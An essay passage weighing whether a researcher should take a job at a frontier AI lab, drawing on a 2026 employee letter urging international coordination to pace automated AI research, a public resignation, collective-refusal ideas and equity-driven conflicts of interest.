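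A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" is the best evidence that AI workers see the problem as a collective one. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it in July 2026. The number later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace the frontier of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow things down alone.

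The signers didn't refuse anything, and they could go back to work after signing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to coordinate later, not for a slower pace now. But the letter bears on Hannah's choice because it shows that well over a thousand people inside these companies want the means to slow down and think they can't do so one at a time. If that is their situation, telling each of them that somebody else will do the work helps keep that claim true.

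One way out is a conditional promise. An employee could promise to stop certain work if, say, 500 named colleagues at several companies promised the same, with nobody bound until the number was reached. Nobody would have to make a sacrifice unless enough others refused for it to matter. The letter's signers haven't proposed this, and it would be difficult to arrange, but a utilitarian who tells Hannah that her refusal would be useless should at least want to know whether she could refuse with others.

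Carlsmith considers the idea that companies in a race are like players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. He replies that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint won't get them to hold back. This is a serious objection to Anthropic stopping alone. It is weaker against a joint refusal by most of the leading companies, which could gain time even if a few stragglers who were far enough behind carried on.

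Trust between the companies also matters here. Zarkesh was struck that OpenAI published closely guarded measurements of how well its base models predict text, with no assurance that other companies would do the same. He grants that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits its own position, but he still sees the decision as an act of good faith. If he is right, the belief that the other companies will never cooperate is worth rechecking from time to time, and people who took jobs because of it in 2024 may need to reconsider it.

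One refusal can sometimes lead to others. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who objected that he hadn't told people what to do about the danger. He did suggest a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of AI models, as International Business Times reports. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after his resignation, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Nobody can say how much of this was due to him. Williams thought that George was too obscure to set an example, and Hannah would be too if she turned down an offer that nobody had heard of. Coxon had an audience because he had worked inside a laboratory, which is Ben's argument for joining one and then resigning publicly. Lawrence warned that it is always tempting to wait for the next chance. He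 thought that very few people had managed to limit the damage from inside, and said that the example people keep mentioning is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024.

### What acceptance pays

A different choice looks suspicious in George's story than in Hannah's. Nobody would think George was trying to get rich if he took the job, and he would give up a good deal by refusing it.

In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one person put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Much of the pay is in equity, and according to Nolan, by September 2026 the company was planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The work also brings status, interesting problems and clever colleagues. Hannah could probably find another comfortable job, but accepting this one might make her rich. The argument that somebody worse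 would take the post therefore favours the choice that would also be best for her, so she has reason to check it more carefully than George needed to. Yudkowsky applied the same principle to people who think they should seize power for everyone's good.

One critic asked Carlsmith why someone whose work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe should stand to lose a fortune if he said so. An Anthropic employee replied that his equity hardly affected his judgement, and that friends and a secure, prestigious job affected it more. Someone else answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith conceded that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the equity for the time being, keep his finances in a state that would let him leave, and reconsider later. He gave weight to the good he could do by donating, and admitted that he also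 cared about money for his family and his own freedom.

Self-image, as well as money, can bias someone towards joining a laboratory. Zarkesh thinks that people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful, and that he didn't recognise his own motivated reasoning until he had left. This is a form of moral self-indulgence that Williams described, since a person can be attached to seeing himself as the careful one among his colleagues. But Zarkesh's testimony needs the same scrutiny, because someone who has quit has a reason to believe that quitting was right.

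People can also gain by refusing. Hannah may have friends who despise the laboratories, and a public resignation can quickly make a researcher famous. Coxon did give something up, though less than some headlines suggested. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz later noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. These facts make it harder to explain his warning as an attempt to raise the value of his shares, though they don't show that he was right about the risk.

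The questions that test whether a refusal is self-indulgent work just as well on an acceptance. Hannah could ask whether she would still take the job if it paid a university lecturer's salary, or if her friends would never learn that she was working on safety. She could also ask what she would do in the job that her replacement would not. The friend's argument requires a difference in what she and her replacement would do, so it is not enough for her to say that she is a more responsible person.

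Ben suggested a more practical safeguard. Before joining, an employee could publish a list of the developments that would make her leave and choose three outsiders to meet every quarter, any two of whom could tell her to quit. Lawrence doubted that applicants would agree to this, or that the companies would hire them if they did. He thought somebody should try it and find out.
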